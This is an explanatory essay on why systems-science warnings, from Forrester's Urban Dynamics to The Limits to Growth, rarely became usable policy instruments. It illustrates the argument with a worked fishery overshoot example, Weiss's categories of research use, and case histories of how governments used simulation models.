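# Why systems-science warnings about civilization rarely became policy instruments

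## What turns a diagnosis of a system into something a government can act on

Systems science studies how the parts of a whole affect one another over time. One branch, system dynamics, simulates those interactions on a computer; the engineer Jay Forrester began developing it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1956. Since 1969, when Forrester published a model of a city, researchers have used models of whole systems to warn that cities, economies or the planet are heading for serious trouble. A few warnings about the planet became numbers that governments had to use. These include carbon budgets, which state how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen level, and the social cost of carbon, which puts a price on the damage from emitting one more tonne. Most warnings never became numbers like these. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on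 the conflict between economic growth and a finite planet, changed how people think more than what any government decided, as did later work on planetary boundaries and global risks. Researchers who now warn about what AI may do to institutions and the balance of power face a similar difficulty.

These warnings are all system-level diagnoses. They claim that the danger arises from how the parts of a system interact, and that no single actor's conduct explains it. Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, described visits to companies with falling market share or unstable employment, where managers usually blamed outside forces. Forrester's group put the managers' own stated policies into a computer model and often found that the interactions among those policies were enough to produce the trouble. A system-level diagnosis is hard to act on because it leaves open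 who should do what.

### A fishery that overshoots

In a hypothetical fishery, the fish regrow by 50 tonnes a year. The fleet catches 40 tonnes in the first year, and its catch rises by 5 percent each year after. The fish in the water are a stock, a quantity that accumulates. Regrowth and catch are flows, the rates at which the stock fills and drains. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) describes stocks as the state of a system and flows as the activity that changes it.

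The catch reaches 42 tonnes after one year, 48.6 after four and 51.1 after five, so it passes regrowth in year five. If the water holds 500 tonnes of fish at the outset, the stock develops like this:

| Year | Catch (tonnes) | Change in stock | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | +10.0 | 510 |
| 4 | 48.6 | +1.4 | 529 |
| 5 | 51.1 | −1.1 | 528 |
| 9 | 62.1 | −12.1 | 497 |
| 15 | 83.2 | −33.2 | 354 |
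| 21 | 111.4 | −61.4 | 60 |
| 22 | 110, all that remains | −60 | 0 |

The stock grows until year five and does not fall below its original 500 tonnes until year nine. Anyone who compares the two flows can forecast the decline in year zero with simple arithmetic. An official who waits for the fish count to drop below its original level notices the problem four years after the flows have crossed. This delay, a lag between a cause and its effect or between an event and the response to it, makes the necessary cut larger. Holding the catch to 50 tonnes would reduce it by 2 percent in year five and by almost a fifth in year nine.

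The catch grows because of a feedback loop, a chain of causes that returns to its start. A larger catch brings more profit, owners use the profit to buy boats, and more boats bring a larger catch. This loop is reinforcing because it strengthens whatever change began it. A balancing loop counteracts the change. As fish become scarce, owners spend more to find them, profits fall, and owners stop buying boats. Without a regulator, only the balancing loop limits the fishery's growth.

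How well the brake works depends partly on how efficiently the boats catch fish. In *Thinking in Systems* (2008), Donella Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, described a fuller model of a fishery. Boats last 20 years, the fleet grows by 5 percent a year when profits allow, and scarce fish cost more to catch. In one run the harvest overshoots slightly, then levels off at a rate the fish can sustain. When Meadows raised the catch per unit of equipment a little, as sonar would, the harvest began to swing up and down. Still better equipment weakened the brake, because boats could make money from very thin stocks, and fish and fleet collapsed together. In this model, fish regrow slowly when they are crowded, fastest at a middling density and slowly again when they are few. The table simplifies regrowth to a constant 50 tonnes, so a real stock would probably fail sooner than the last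 rows show.

Overshoot means growth past a sustainable level because the signal to stop arrives late. Meadows, Randers and Meadows name three ingredients in *A Synopsis*, a summary of their 30-year update to *The Limits to Growth*: rapid growth, a limit, and a delay or mistake in perceiving the limit and responding to it. The fishery has all three. Doubling its starting stock from 500 to 1,000 tonnes delays the year the fish run out by only six years, from year 22 to year 28. In the oil field model in *Thinking in Systems*, where extraction capital grows at the same 5 percent, each doubling of the oil in the ground postpones the peak by only about 14 years.

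### From the diagnosis to a quota

A fisheries minister who believed a correct diagnosis, such as that the catch will exceed regrowth by a certain date, would still not know what to put in a regulation.

A policy lever is a measure that an identified actor can adopt or adjust and whose effect on the danger can be traced. In the fishery, an example would be a quota of 2.5 tonnes a year for each of 20 licensed boats, checked at landing. The quotas total 50 tonnes, the same figure as in the warning, but they also specify which boats are limited, how much each may catch and where the catch is checked.

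1. An addressee, meaning a body with the authority to act on the request. Here it is the ministry that issues the licences. For fish on the high seas there may be no such body.
2. A measurable quantity that the addressee can change. The ministry cannot order fish to breed, and nobody can weigh the health of the sea. Inspectors can weigh landed fish.
3. A limit or a price. The limit here is 50 tonnes. A fee on each landed tonne would be the alternative, with less certainty about the total catch.
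4. A rule for sharing the task. Twenty skippers can agree that 50 tonnes is the right total while each expects the other nineteen to cut back. Equal shares are one rule and shares by past catch are another, and the biology does not settle which is fairer. A fee would do the sharing by itself, since each skipper would decide how much fishing still pays.
5. A procedure that requires the number's use. Inspectors weigh every landing, and a boat that has landed its 2.5 tonnes must stop for the year. Without this step the 50 tonnes are advice.

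These five conditions are a working test for comparing the cases that follow, and are not based on an established theory. A lever that meets them can still be a bad one. If the fish actually regrow by 45 tonnes a year, a fleet that obeys the quota still removes 5 tonnes too many. Skippers may also throw small fish overboard and land only large ones, so that the inspectors' figures understate how much fish is killed. System dynamics calls this policy resistance, which Ford defines as the delay, dilution or defeat of a policy by unforeseen reactions.

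The test most closely resembles a list by Carol Weiss, a Harvard professor who spent much of her career studying what governments do with research. According to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss thought a commissioned study could directly change a decision only through an extraordinary coincidence of circumstances. There must be a well-defined decision and officials with jurisdiction over it. The research must fit the choice they face, and its findings must be clear, arrive in time and not run against "strong political interests".

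The five conditions deliberately leave out the absence of hostile interests. Whether most warnings did not become policy because of opposing interests or because of their poor form is in dispute, and a test that required the absence of opposition would settle the question by definition. The fifth condition already comes close to doing so, because researchers can supply a quantity, a limit and even a formula for sharing, but only a government can oblige itself to use them. If the successful warnings all meet the five conditions, one reason may be that governments bind themselves to numbers they have already decided to accept.

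Weiss would probably also have objected to the idea that a diagnosis needs an addressee. *Evaluation for Decisions*, Weiss's 1987 address to the American Evaluation Association, criticized colleagues for writing as if a benevolent despot would read their results and carry them out, when most decisions come from many people bargaining. The objection is fair, but an addressee need not decide alone. A fisheries ministry may bargain with the fleet for years and still be the body that signs the quota.

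### What counts as using research

A government can use research without adopting a policy instrument. Research use is instrumental when the research changes a particular decision, conceptual when it changes how people think about a problem, and symbolic when someone cites it to justify a decision already made. Weiss's work is the usual source for these distinctions, and the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets them out at length.

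In the fishery, use is instrumental if the ministry derives the quota from the biologists' estimate. The test is whether a different estimate would have changed the decision. Had the biologists found a regrowth of 45 tonnes, each boat would have received 2.25. Use is conceptual if officials come to see the fish as a stock that the fleet can exhaust and, some years later, refuse a subsidy for sonar. It is symbolic if a minister who had long wanted to exclude foreign boats cites the biologists' report in parliament to justify doing so. One report can be used in all three ways, and the National Research Council warns that they are hard to tell apart in practice, partly because officials can seldom say how a piece of knowledge affected them.

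The National Research Council gives the United States census as an example of instrumental use, since its results translate almost by formula into seats in Congress. It treats such cases as exceptions and cites an estimate that programs backed by evidence received less than 0.2 percent of the federal government's nonmilitary discretionary spending in 2011. Weiss's experience was more typical. *In Conversation* (Dale, 2003) reports that the government asked Weiss in the 1960s to evaluate a War on Poverty program, received three volumes and never replied.

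Ideas from many studies gradually shape how officials define problems and which options they consider. Weiss called this process enlightenment and thought it far more common than the direct use of research. Over decades, it may matter more than any one regulation. But Weiss pointed out that it spreads bad ideas along with good ones, and no one can trace its effect to a particular decision.

Influence on policy is hard to trace, which explains the appeal of measures that can be counted, such as sales. *The Limits to Growth* sold more than 30 million copies in 30 languages, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*. Those sales show that a great many people were interested, but not that an official with the relevant authority read the book or that it changed a decision.

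Citations in government documents are a better measure of research's influence on policy, but they can overstate or understate it. A citation may be merely decorative, and *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use*, a study of databases that track such citations, counted them without trying to establish how much each cited article had shaped the document, or how much the document had shaped law or practice. Policymakers also often leave out the research that informed them, and some never knew of it. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) mentions school districts that adopt a curriculum without knowing that research supports it. Establishing instrumental use requires finding the decision and working out what would have happened without the research.

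Most of what scholars know about how governments act on a diagnosis comes from studies of schools, health and welfare. An annotated bibliography from the National Academies found very few studies of how social science enters environmental decisions. Applying Weiss's categories to warnings about the whole planet therefore extends them beyond most of the evidence, though the extension is a natural one.

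### Two explanations for weak uptake

There are two main explanations for why so few system-level warnings were used directly in policy. One is that the warnings were not addressed to a particular body and included no limit or rule for sharing the task, so even a willing government had nothing to adopt. The other is that groups whose interests they threatened would have resisted them in any form.

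In a 2007 article, Forrester wrote that the failure to reach governments "lies directly with the system dynamics profession and not with those in government". *How Small System Dynamics Models Can Help the Public Policy Process*, by Ghaffarzadegan, Lyneis and Richardson, quotes this passage and mainly proposes building models small enough for a policymaker to follow. Forrester's article instead argues that modelers must first win over the public, because no decision maker has the power and courage to reverse an ingrained policy against public expectations.

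Weiss's 1987 address gives reason to doubt that putting a diagnosis in better form is enough to get it acted on. Evaluators had been told for years to find the key decision maker, study only what that person has authority to change, keep the report short and make explicit recommendations. Weiss judged that those who followed this advice conscientiously had "indifferent success", with exceptions mainly in small programs where interests did not diverge much. One reason Weiss gave was that staff, administrators and clients grow comfortable with a program as it is, until their interests set around it "hard as concrete". Meadows and colleagues describe a similar reaction to *The Limits to Growth*. They write that economists, industrialists, politicians and advocates for the Third World were outraged by the suggestion that societies should deliberately reduce population growth and material consumption.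 These critics objected to the content, so a quota table would not have satisfied them. But Meadows and colleagues were describing their own critics, some of whom had technical complaints about how the model treated technology and markets.

Officials sometimes welcome findings that challenge them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, notes on a guest lecture by Weiss, describes a 1970s survey in which mental health officials and administrators, among others, read short summaries of 50 studies and judged whether they would rely on them. Studies that challenged their agency's policy scored higher, although Weiss had expected respondents to favor findings that agreed with their beliefs. But the survey measured only what people said they would do, and they welcomed challenges to their thinking more than to their actions. It is therefore better evidence about conceptual use, in which research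 changes how officials think, than about policy instruments.

The most instructive case in Weiss's work is D.A.R.E., a drug prevention program that police officers taught in American elementary schools. According to the lecture notes, 60 to 80 percent of school districts ran it. Evaluations found that children who took the course were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers, but districts kept it anyway, many because they valued the contact between pupils and police. The U.S. Department of Education then required districts to choose only prevention programs backed by scientific evidence, and support for D.A.R.E. fell (Weiss, Murphy‐Graham and colleagues 2008, *The Fairy Godmother—and Her Warts*).

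This gives some support to the form explanation, because the evaluations had been available for years but gained influence only when a procedure required their use. According to the lecture notes, though, the decline also happened because teenage drug abuse no longer looked like the crisis it had been in the early 1980s. The rule had problems too, since the evidence for some of the approved programs was thin and the approval procedure looked biased. Giving up police visits to classrooms is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up economic growth.

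Even when governments are required to use evidence, the resulting policy can still fail when it is carried out. Kelstrup, Jørgensen and Hansen (2025), in *Why may evidence-based policies fail to improve policy performance*, compared Danish school and employment policies after 2000 and found that basing policy on evidence did not solve the performance problems in either field. A large school reform in 2014 conflicted with the professional norms of the teachers who had to carry it out. They resisted, and the reform failed so badly that the education ministry went back to working with the profession.

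The fishery shows what evidence would separate the two explanations, interests and form. In year zero a quota of 50 tonnes doesn't reduce anyone's catch, because the fleet lands only 40. In year nine the same quota cuts the catch by almost a fifth, and some of that loss falls on owners who have just paid for new boats. If a ministry would accept the quota in year zero but refuses it in year nine, it is responding to interests, because the form has not changed. If it ignores the biologists' warning one spring and adopts their quota the next, while the boats and debts stay the same, form made the difference. Real cases seldom hold one of the two constant. A warning that calls for change across a whole economy makes many opponents, and for much the same reason there is no single office to send it to.

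## Urban Dynamics and the use of system dynamics models by governments

A warning about a city ought to be easier to address than one about a whole economy, because a city has a mayor, a council and a planning department. Forrester's first model of a public problem was of a city, and John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, helped with it. Collins had just completed his second term when he came to MIT as a visiting professor in January 1968. He had had polio and needed a building with disabled access. According to Wood (2012), in *The Engineers and the Urban System, 1968-1974*, Forrester worked in such a building and the office next to his was vacant. Their conversations led to *Urban Dynamics* (1969), in which Forrester argued that the main American programs for poor city districts ranged from useless to very harmful, and that cities should demolish some of their cheapest housing.

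### A city in nine stocks

Forrester modelled a typical American city on a fixed area of land. The model has nine stocks, three each for businesses, housing and people. The lifetimes in the table are averages from The Harvard Crimson's *An Answer From the Computer* (1971).

| | Newest or best off | Middle | Oldest or worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | New enterprise (12 years) | Mature business (20 years) | Declining industry (30 years) |
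| Housing | Premium (30 years) | Worker (50 years) | Underemployed (50 years) |
| People | Managers and professionals | Skilled and semi-skilled labor | Underemployed |

Businesses and housing age from left to right, and people change class as jobs appear and disappear. Forrester's "underemployed" are mostly unskilled people who are out of work or work part-time.

In a 250-year simulation, the city grows exponentially for about a century. By then buildings cover the land, and most are too new to be worth knocking down, so construction falls sharply. As the existing buildings age, business premises hold fewer jobs, while houses become cheap and poorer families live in them at higher densities. The city settles into a long stagnation with few new businesses and many underemployed residents.

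Poor people move to the simulated city when it is more attractive to them than its surroundings. Bartelet's *Analysis of the boundaries and a possible extension* lists five factors that determine this attractiveness: the chance of moving up into skilled work, vacant cheap housing, public spending per head, jobs for the underemployed, and programs that build low-cost housing. The model multiplies them. Suppose each factor is 1 when arrivals and departures balance, and new housing raises the housing factor to 1.3. People then keep arriving until another factor falls enough to cancel the gain. For example, the job factor could fall to 0.77, since 1.3 × 0.77 is about 1. The newcomers would have homes, but unskilled work would be harder for everyone to find.

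Forrester simulated four programs over 50 years each, and low-cost housing did the most damage. The program used outside money and aimed to house 5 percent of the underemployed each year, but shortages of land and labor held it to an average of 2.5 percent. According to The Harvard Crimson, the new housing took land that businesses could have used and drew in more poor people. Taxes rose to pay for their services, and the higher taxes discouraged business further.

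Migration also undid the other programs. Forrester assumed a training scheme that cost the city nothing and turned 5 percent of the underemployed into skilled workers every year with no failures, yet newcomers still absorbed almost all the benefit. With subsidies from other levels of government, the number of underemployed people per available job was 9 percent higher after 50 years. Direct job creation attracted more job seekers.

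Demolishing cheap housing works by the same mechanism in reverse. It frees land for businesses and makes the city less attractive to poor migrants, so more of the new jobs go to people who already live there. Forrester combined demolition with measures to encourage new business and presented the package as a way for the underemployed to move up.

Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues use URBAN1, a version of Urban Dynamics with only three stocks, to find what causes the simulated city to decay. Housing in URBAN1 lasts longer than business premises and is easier to build in a crowded city. Without those two differences, the city does not decay, though unemployment still rises. Much of the case for demolition therefore depends on two assumptions about buildings that researchers could have checked against a real city's records.

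### Suburbs, data and the measure of success

Forrester treated the city as a closed system in a limitless environment, which left out the suburbs, where businesses and better-off households had been moving since the Second World War. Without suburbs in the model, the city's losses had to come from something inside the city, and Forrester attributed them to aging buildings. The omission also affects the model's results for demolition. A poor family that leaves the simulated city drops out of the results, whether or not it is better off elsewhere, and if every city demolished its cheap housing, such families would have nowhere to go. Forrester accepted that a program for one city succeeds only if it eventually raises the average quality of life in the whole country, which a model of one city cannot test. Forrester's group did try to fill the gap, and a System Dynamics Society list of MIT memos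 includes a 1971 paper by Graham on adding interactions between city and suburb.

Critics, including Aaron Fleisher, a professor of urban planning at MIT, also objected that the book offered no data to support its assumptions. According to Wood, Forrester used no empirical evidence to build the model and relied on Collins to judge whether it was realistic. Forrester replied that people already have enough information about social systems and that their main failing is not seeing what follows from it. This is a reasonable defense of the model's structure, since nobody needs a survey to know that houses age or that people move for work, but a poor defense of the policy conclusions, which depend on how many people move and how much business a cleared site attracts.

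*An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City* (Rider, 1972) came closest to supplying the missing numbers. Rider started from Forrester's model and built an economic model of New York's housing market, using city data on the housing stock, rents, operating costs and returns on capital. In the model, restricting new construction and demolishing more slums drove poor people out of the city, as Forrester had found, but produced little of the improvement in jobs and upward mobility that he had promised. This is the most damaging result for Forrester's recommendation, although a model of the housing market may understate what businesses would do with cleared land.

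In the model's favor, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues point out that the populations of New York, Chicago and Philadelphia rose, levelled off and fell over two centuries, much as the simulated city's did. This is weak evidence, because flight to the suburbs would produce the same curve and New York had grown to a record population by 2000. The model does worse in poor countries. It multiplies the factors that make a city attractive, so a city with no available housing should attract no migrants. But in Manila, people who found no housing built their own, and the share of the metropolitan population living in slums rose from 2 percent in 1946 to 49 percent in 2020. Bartelet still thinks a revised model could be useful, and is surprised that other system dynamics researchers have tested the original so little. White, Dajani and Wright (1974) had similarly concluded in *System Dynamics Approach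 to Urban Planning* that the model did not represent a city accurately but that the method had great potential.

The third objection was that Forrester had built values into the measure of success. He maintained that the four programs failed by any criterion, including their long-range effect on low-income residents. But he chose a criterion when he counted only the residents who remained, and again when he claimed that poor districts suffer from too much housing. *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics* (Jarzynka, 2006) starts from the opposite premise, that adequate and affordable urban housing has been scarce at least since the industrial revolution. Both premises can be true if a city has many cheap buildings but few that are fit to live in.

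Some opponents did not care whether the results were right. *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved* reproduces Forrester's recollection of an MIT professor of social science who said that the results were unacceptable either way.

### Washington and Lowell

The first government interest in *Urban Dynamics* came from people who liked its conclusions. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, President Nixon's assistant for urban affairs, wrote to Forrester in February 1969 to ask him to talk to the staff about what the federal government might do, and he circulated the book in the White House. Wood suspects that the conclusions interested Moynihan more than the reasoning, because the administration wanted arguments against Johnson's antipoverty programs. If so, the use was symbolic. Wood does not trace any particular cut to the book, and Moynihan had his own criticisms of those programs.

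The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) paid $210,000 for a two-year effort to validate the model. The fullest account is Alfeld's 1995 retrospective, *Urban dynamics*. Alfeld directed the urban programs in Forrester's group from 1970 to 1975, so he knew the work well but also had a stake in it. HUD insisted on an advisory committee that included some of the model's harshest critics. Its members, who were trained in econometrics, rejected nearly all of the model because they would not accept any relationship without published data or support from the literature. They also could not try out their own assumptions, because they had little access to the mainframe computer that ran the model. In April 1973, Forrester's group produced papers on the suburbs, on societal values and on how sensitive the results were to the chosen parameters, but HUD decided that the group had nothing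 to offer.

Meanwhile the group was working with Lowell, a former mill city in Massachusetts with persistent unemployment of 12 percent. Old mills covered nearly all of its land, and its leaders concluded from the model that they should save every possible site for employers. A defense firm had built a new factory there, lost its government contract and lent the empty building to the school board for a year. The firm then offered to sell the building cheaply. Lowell badly needed a new high school, but the board refused, arguing in public that no industry could use the site if the school stayed. Six months later Wang Industries bought the building and moved 1,000 jobs into it.

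This looks like instrumental use, since the board gave up something valuable for a reason that came directly from the model. Lowell also offered firms incentives to refurbish their premises and strictly enforced its building code to slow the decay of its housing. Alfeld is sure that the model helped but concedes that nobody could separate its influence from the other influences on the city's decisions. A city with 12 percent unemployment might have kept a factory for industry even without the model.

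Boston's planners were harder to influence. In 1973 the Kennedy Foundation gave $50,000 for Alfeld's group to review the ten-year plan that the Boston Redevelopment Authority was preparing. Business leaders, officials and academics met over lunch every two weeks to discuss a planning paper and the group's response to it. The group warned that Boston was building offices for suburban commuters while its poorer residents lacked the skills to work in them. The planners defended their approach, and the project failed. Alfeld later blamed the group for trying to correct everything at once instead of proposing a small change that politicians might accept.

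In Concord, a well-off town near Boston, prominent residents who wanted to stop growth asked for help. Alfeld and the residents built very simple models, some with only two stocks. The town bought building lots along its scenic roads and limited the expansion of its utilities. Between 1970 and 1990, its population rose only from 15,000 to 16,500, while the price of a typical three-bedroom house rose from $42,500 to more than $300,000. Existing owners profited, and young families could no longer afford to move there.

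Alfeld then became planning director of Marlborough, a city of 30,000, and drew up a plan based almost entirely on the ideas in *Urban Dynamics*. It included repairs to old neighborhoods, a parking lot that kept a boot factory from leaving, and the purchase of woodland to slow new housing. The council and both local newspapers supported the plan, and Alfeld never mentioned the model to any of them.

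### The argument for small models

Forrester's group later modeled the whole world, in work that led to World3 and *The Limits to Growth*. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues argue that modelers who want to influence policy should instead build small models, with a few significant stocks and at most seven or eight major feedback loops. Officials can see the whole structure of such a model at once, change any assumption and understand why the result changed. They can also explain the reasoning to the other people whose support they need.

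The main example from government is a welfare model. A federal law of 1996 replaced potentially lifelong support for poor families with temporary assistance and shifted responsibility to states and counties. In January 1997 a coalition of New York State agencies and three county governments began working with modelers on how to respond. One of the resulting models has two stocks, families on assistance and families who have left it for work that is often temporary or badly paid. Families stay in the second stock for ten months on average. Some then move into secure employment, and the rest return to assistance. The number who return each month is

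returning families = (families in insecure work ÷ 10) × probability of returning.

Officials had concentrated on helping families on assistance find a first job. In the simulation, increasing that help by 20 percent moved more families into insecure work, where support services were overloaded, and the number on assistance eventually rose. The same increase in support for families already in work lowered it. Families are more likely to return to assistance when services for working families have too many clients. Of 3,000 families in insecure work, 300 leave it each month. If the probability of returning to assistance is 0.5, 150 of them go back, and if it rises to 0.7, 210 do. (The 3,000 families and both probabilities are illustrative.)

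The result depends on how steeply the probability rises with the load on services, a curve the modelers drew from meetings with experts. When they held the probability constant, more help with finding a first job reduced the number of people on assistance, as officials expected. Because the model is small, this dependence is easy to find, which supports the argument of Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues. It does not show that a small model changes policy. They write that the project played an important role in developing and testing policies for the state, but they name no budget or rule that changed because of it, and one of them, Richardson, had worked on the project.

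They acknowledge that small models have drawbacks. Officials often want the model to include every cause they can think of and to show their own department separately. A small model may also omit an important feedback loop, and a modeler may have to build a large model first to learn which loops to keep. Their survey of the field also covers tobacco, chronic illness and polio, and cites a 2007 analysis in *The Lancet* by Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens that favored eradicating polio over controlling it indefinitely. That analysis at least compared two options that health agencies could choose between, though this does not show that it determined their choice.

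### Climate negotiators as clients

Climate negotiators had a recurring need for a simulator like C-ROADS. Governments had pledged to limit warming to 2°C, but negotiators could not tell what each new set of proposals would add up to. Sterman, Fiddaman and colleagues (2012), in *Climate Interactive*, explain that existing climate models were too slow for negotiations and that policymakers could not see how they worked. C-ROADS, developed by Climate Interactive, a group that builds such tools, with Ventana Systems and MIT's Sloan School of Management, quickly calculates the carbon dioxide concentration and temperature that would result from the emission cuts countries offer.

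In January 2010, just after the Copenhagen climate conference, The Dartmouth's *Climate simulator plays role in COP15* reported that only the United States and China were officially using the simulator. The developers were meeting Chinese officials that week to prepare a version for them. Climate Interactive's *Quotes from Users* contains the most specific evidence of how American officials used the results. John Holdren, the White House science adviser under President Obama, included the results in briefings and memos for the president, and the American team used them in discussions with other countries before the Paris agreement of 2015. Eric Maltzer, a climate analyst at the State Department, called the modelers "the backbone of our analytic work here".

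The developer chose these testimonials, but they come from named officials describing their own work, which is better evidence than exists for most models. They show that the State Department relied on C-ROADS for analysis. None of the officials identifies a pledge or negotiating position that would have been different without it. Tim Wirth, a former senator, said the simulator would have changed the outcome at Kyoto in 1997, but nobody can test that claim. C-ROADS calculates how far a set of pledges falls short of the limit, and governments still have to argue over who should make up the difference.

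En-ROADS, a companion simulator, lets users test how climate and energy policies, such as a carbon tax, would affect temperature. Climate Interactive reports in *Who We Are* that it has used En-ROADS to brief dozens of senators, representatives and staff members from both parties. More than 440,000 people have used C-ROADS, and in April 2026 Climate Interactive announced research under a headline saying that simulations support decision-makers in taking climate action. The number of briefings does not show whether any of them changed a vote or the text of a bill, though a briefing may well change how a senator thinks about climate policy.

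### Whether the client matters more than the model

In Massachusetts, Lowell, Concord and Marlborough acted on the theory, and Boston did not. The quality of the model cannot explain much of this difference, because the theory and its flaws were similar in all four cases. A pending decision explains part of it, since Lowell had a building to accept or refuse and Concord had land to buy. But Boston also had decisions to make, because it was writing a ten-year plan. Its planners had not asked for advice, and a foundation was paying outsiders to criticize their work. A pending decision seems to help a model get used only when the people making the decision want the model.

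This is close to saying that governments use models they already agree with. Concord's residents wanted to stop growth before they saw a simulation, and Lowell's leaders wanted industry. Neither city had to carry out the large-scale demolition that made *Urban Dynamics* notorious. Alfeld's later work for Palm Coast, a private development in Florida, followed the client's needs even more closely. The developer wanted to persuade officials to require less affordable housing at the start, and work on the model intensified before permit hearings and slackened once the permits came through.

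Model quality mattered more at HUD than in a single town, because a town that follows a bad model mainly hurts itself, while HUD had to decide whether to endorse a method that cities across the country might then adopt. Rider's findings suggest that the committee was right to ask for data, even if it showed little interest in understanding the method.

The tools city planners used afterwards also suggest that both the client and the model's quality matter. *Urban Modeling Traditions*, a review by O'Neill, Rahmanadad and colleagues, describes how large integrated models lost ground during the 1970s as critics questioned whether anyone could verify them and whether they addressed real problems. Many of these models moved to universities, while planning offices kept narrower tools, such as travel forecasts, which help them judge a proposed highway or transit line. These forecasts often take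 the location of homes and jobs as given, so they leave out how a new road changes where people live, which is the kind of feedback Forrester wanted planners to see.

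## The Limits to Growth: how the model worked and how its projections have fared

After modeling a city, Forrester modeled the whole world in *World Dynamics* (1971). A team at MIT then built a larger world model, World3, for the Club of Rome, an international group of businesspeople, scientists and officials. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens presented the results to general readers in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). They concluded that if the world continued as it had since 1900, growth in population and industry would end within a hundred years, most probably in a sudden decline.

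World3 simulates the years 1900 to 2100 and has five connected sectors: population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and persistent pollution. Every quantity is a global total or average. The model combines all minerals and fossil fuels into one stock, and all long-lived wastes that harm health or soil into another.

Two reinforcing loops produce growth in the model. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. More factories produce more output, and owners invest part of it in further factories. The loops that counteract growth are slower. Pollution shortens lives and damages farmland, but only after about 20 years. Higher incomes reduce the number of children people want, and *The Limits to Growth* assumes that this change takes a generation or two.

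*The Limits to Growth* had little data for many of these links. For the effect of pollution on life expectancy, it tested several possible curves in the model. The choice did not change the general course of events, so the book settled on a guess that ten times the pollution level at the time would hardly affect lifetimes and a hundred times would affect them greatly.

### How the cost of mining ends growth

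Companies extract the richest and most accessible ores first, so each further tonne takes more equipment. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) reports that extraction in World3 takes 5 percent of industrial capital until nearly half the resources are gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 60 percent when a quarter remains.

Two simplified equations show what this does to industry:

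output = (1 − f) × K ÷ v

yearly change in K = s × output − K ÷ L

Here K is industrial capital and f the fraction of it that extraction takes. Producing one unit of output a year requires v units of capital, owners reinvest a share s of the output, and capital lasts L years on average. Together the equations give

growth rate of K = s × (1 − f) ÷ v − 1 ÷ L.

With illustrative values of 0.3 for s, 3 for v and 20 years for L, capital grows by 4.5 percent a year when extraction uses 5 percent of it. When extraction uses half, investment only replaces the capital that wears out. At 60 percent, capital shrinks by 1 percent a year, even though owners still reinvest the same share of output.

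The change comes quickly because use grows exponentially. *The Limits to Growth* assumed that the resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use grows by 4 percent a year, they last about 60 years, and the stock falls from half to a quarter of its 1970 level in about nine. Doubling the supply adds about 16 years.

### The runs, with and without technology

In the standard run, human values and the workings of the economy stay as they were between 1900 and 1970. About 95 percent of the original resources are still in the ground in 1970, and growth continues into the early decades of the 21st century. Then investment can no longer replace capital as fast as it wears out. Industry contracts, farms lose fertilizer and fuel, and hospitals lose supplies. Population keeps rising for a while, partly because so many people are still young, and falls once hunger and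 poor health care push up the death rate.

The authors then changed the assumptions, mostly in the direction that optimists about technology would have wanted.

| Run | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No major change | Resource costs end growth, then collapse |
| Doubled resources | Twice the resources | Pollution ends growth, then collapse |
| Recycling | Twice the resources, and a quarter of the virgin material per unit of output from 1975 | Pollution ends growth, and population falls further |
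| Comprehensive technology | Practically unlimited resources, 75 percent recycling, pollution at a quarter of its 1970 value, doubled farm yields, birth control everywhere | Collapse late in the 21st century |
| Stabilized world | Technology, two-child families, longer-lasting capital, more services and fewer goods, capital diverted to protect farmland | No collapse |

In the technology runs, removing one limit lets the economy grow until it reaches another. Only the stabilized run also stops growth, and *The Limits to Growth* recommended this course.

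It's hard to see who could have followed the recommendation. The run requires perfect birth control and an average desired family size of two children worldwide. No government sets the world's population or its stock of factories, and World3 does not divide the world into countries, so it could not provide national targets. *The Limits to Growth* says that a state of global equilibrium "could be designed" to satisfy everyone's basic material needs, but the sentence does not identify who would design it. A finance minister could have accepted the whole argument without learning how much growth their own country should give up.

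Twenty years later the authors set "enough" at industrial output of $350 per person per year, which they called roughly South Korea's level. In *Lethal Model 2*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (1992) objected that South Korea's output per person was $7,190. Dennis Meadows told him that the figure referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus converted this to about $1,900 of national output per person, still less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. A treasury could not have used the figure as a target while one of its authors and an economist disagreed about what it measured.

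### Prices, substitutes and assumptions

Nordhaus had been criticizing these models since 1973, when he published a paper on *World Dynamics* with the subtitle "measurements without data". Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends *The Limits to Growth*, thinks Nordhaus was clearly attacking that book too.

The main objection was that World3 leaves out how markets respond to scarcity. If copper runs short, its price rises, and firms recycle it, use less of it or switch to aluminum. World3 has no prices to set this off. Nordhaus's own model makes output depend on technology H, labor L, resources R, land T and capital K:

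output = H × L^0.6 × R^0.1 × T^0.1 × K^0.2

Each exponent is approximately its input's share of income. If everything else stays the same, halving the flow of resources multiplies output by 0.5^0.1, or about 0.93, a loss of 7 percent. Technology that improved by 1 percent a year would make up the loss in seven years.

This optimistic result depends on the exponent of 0.1 staying small. Nordhaus shows that when inputs are poor substitutes for one another, the exponent of the slowest-growing input rises toward 1, unless technology happens to reduce the need for that input in particular. Halving resources would then nearly halve output. Turner makes a similar point about the single resource stock in World3. The stock is the sum of all materials if they replace each other easily, but the scarcest one sets the limit if they don't. The evidence up to 1992 supported Nordhaus at least in part, because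 World3's modelers had to lower its resource use per unit of output to match what had happened.

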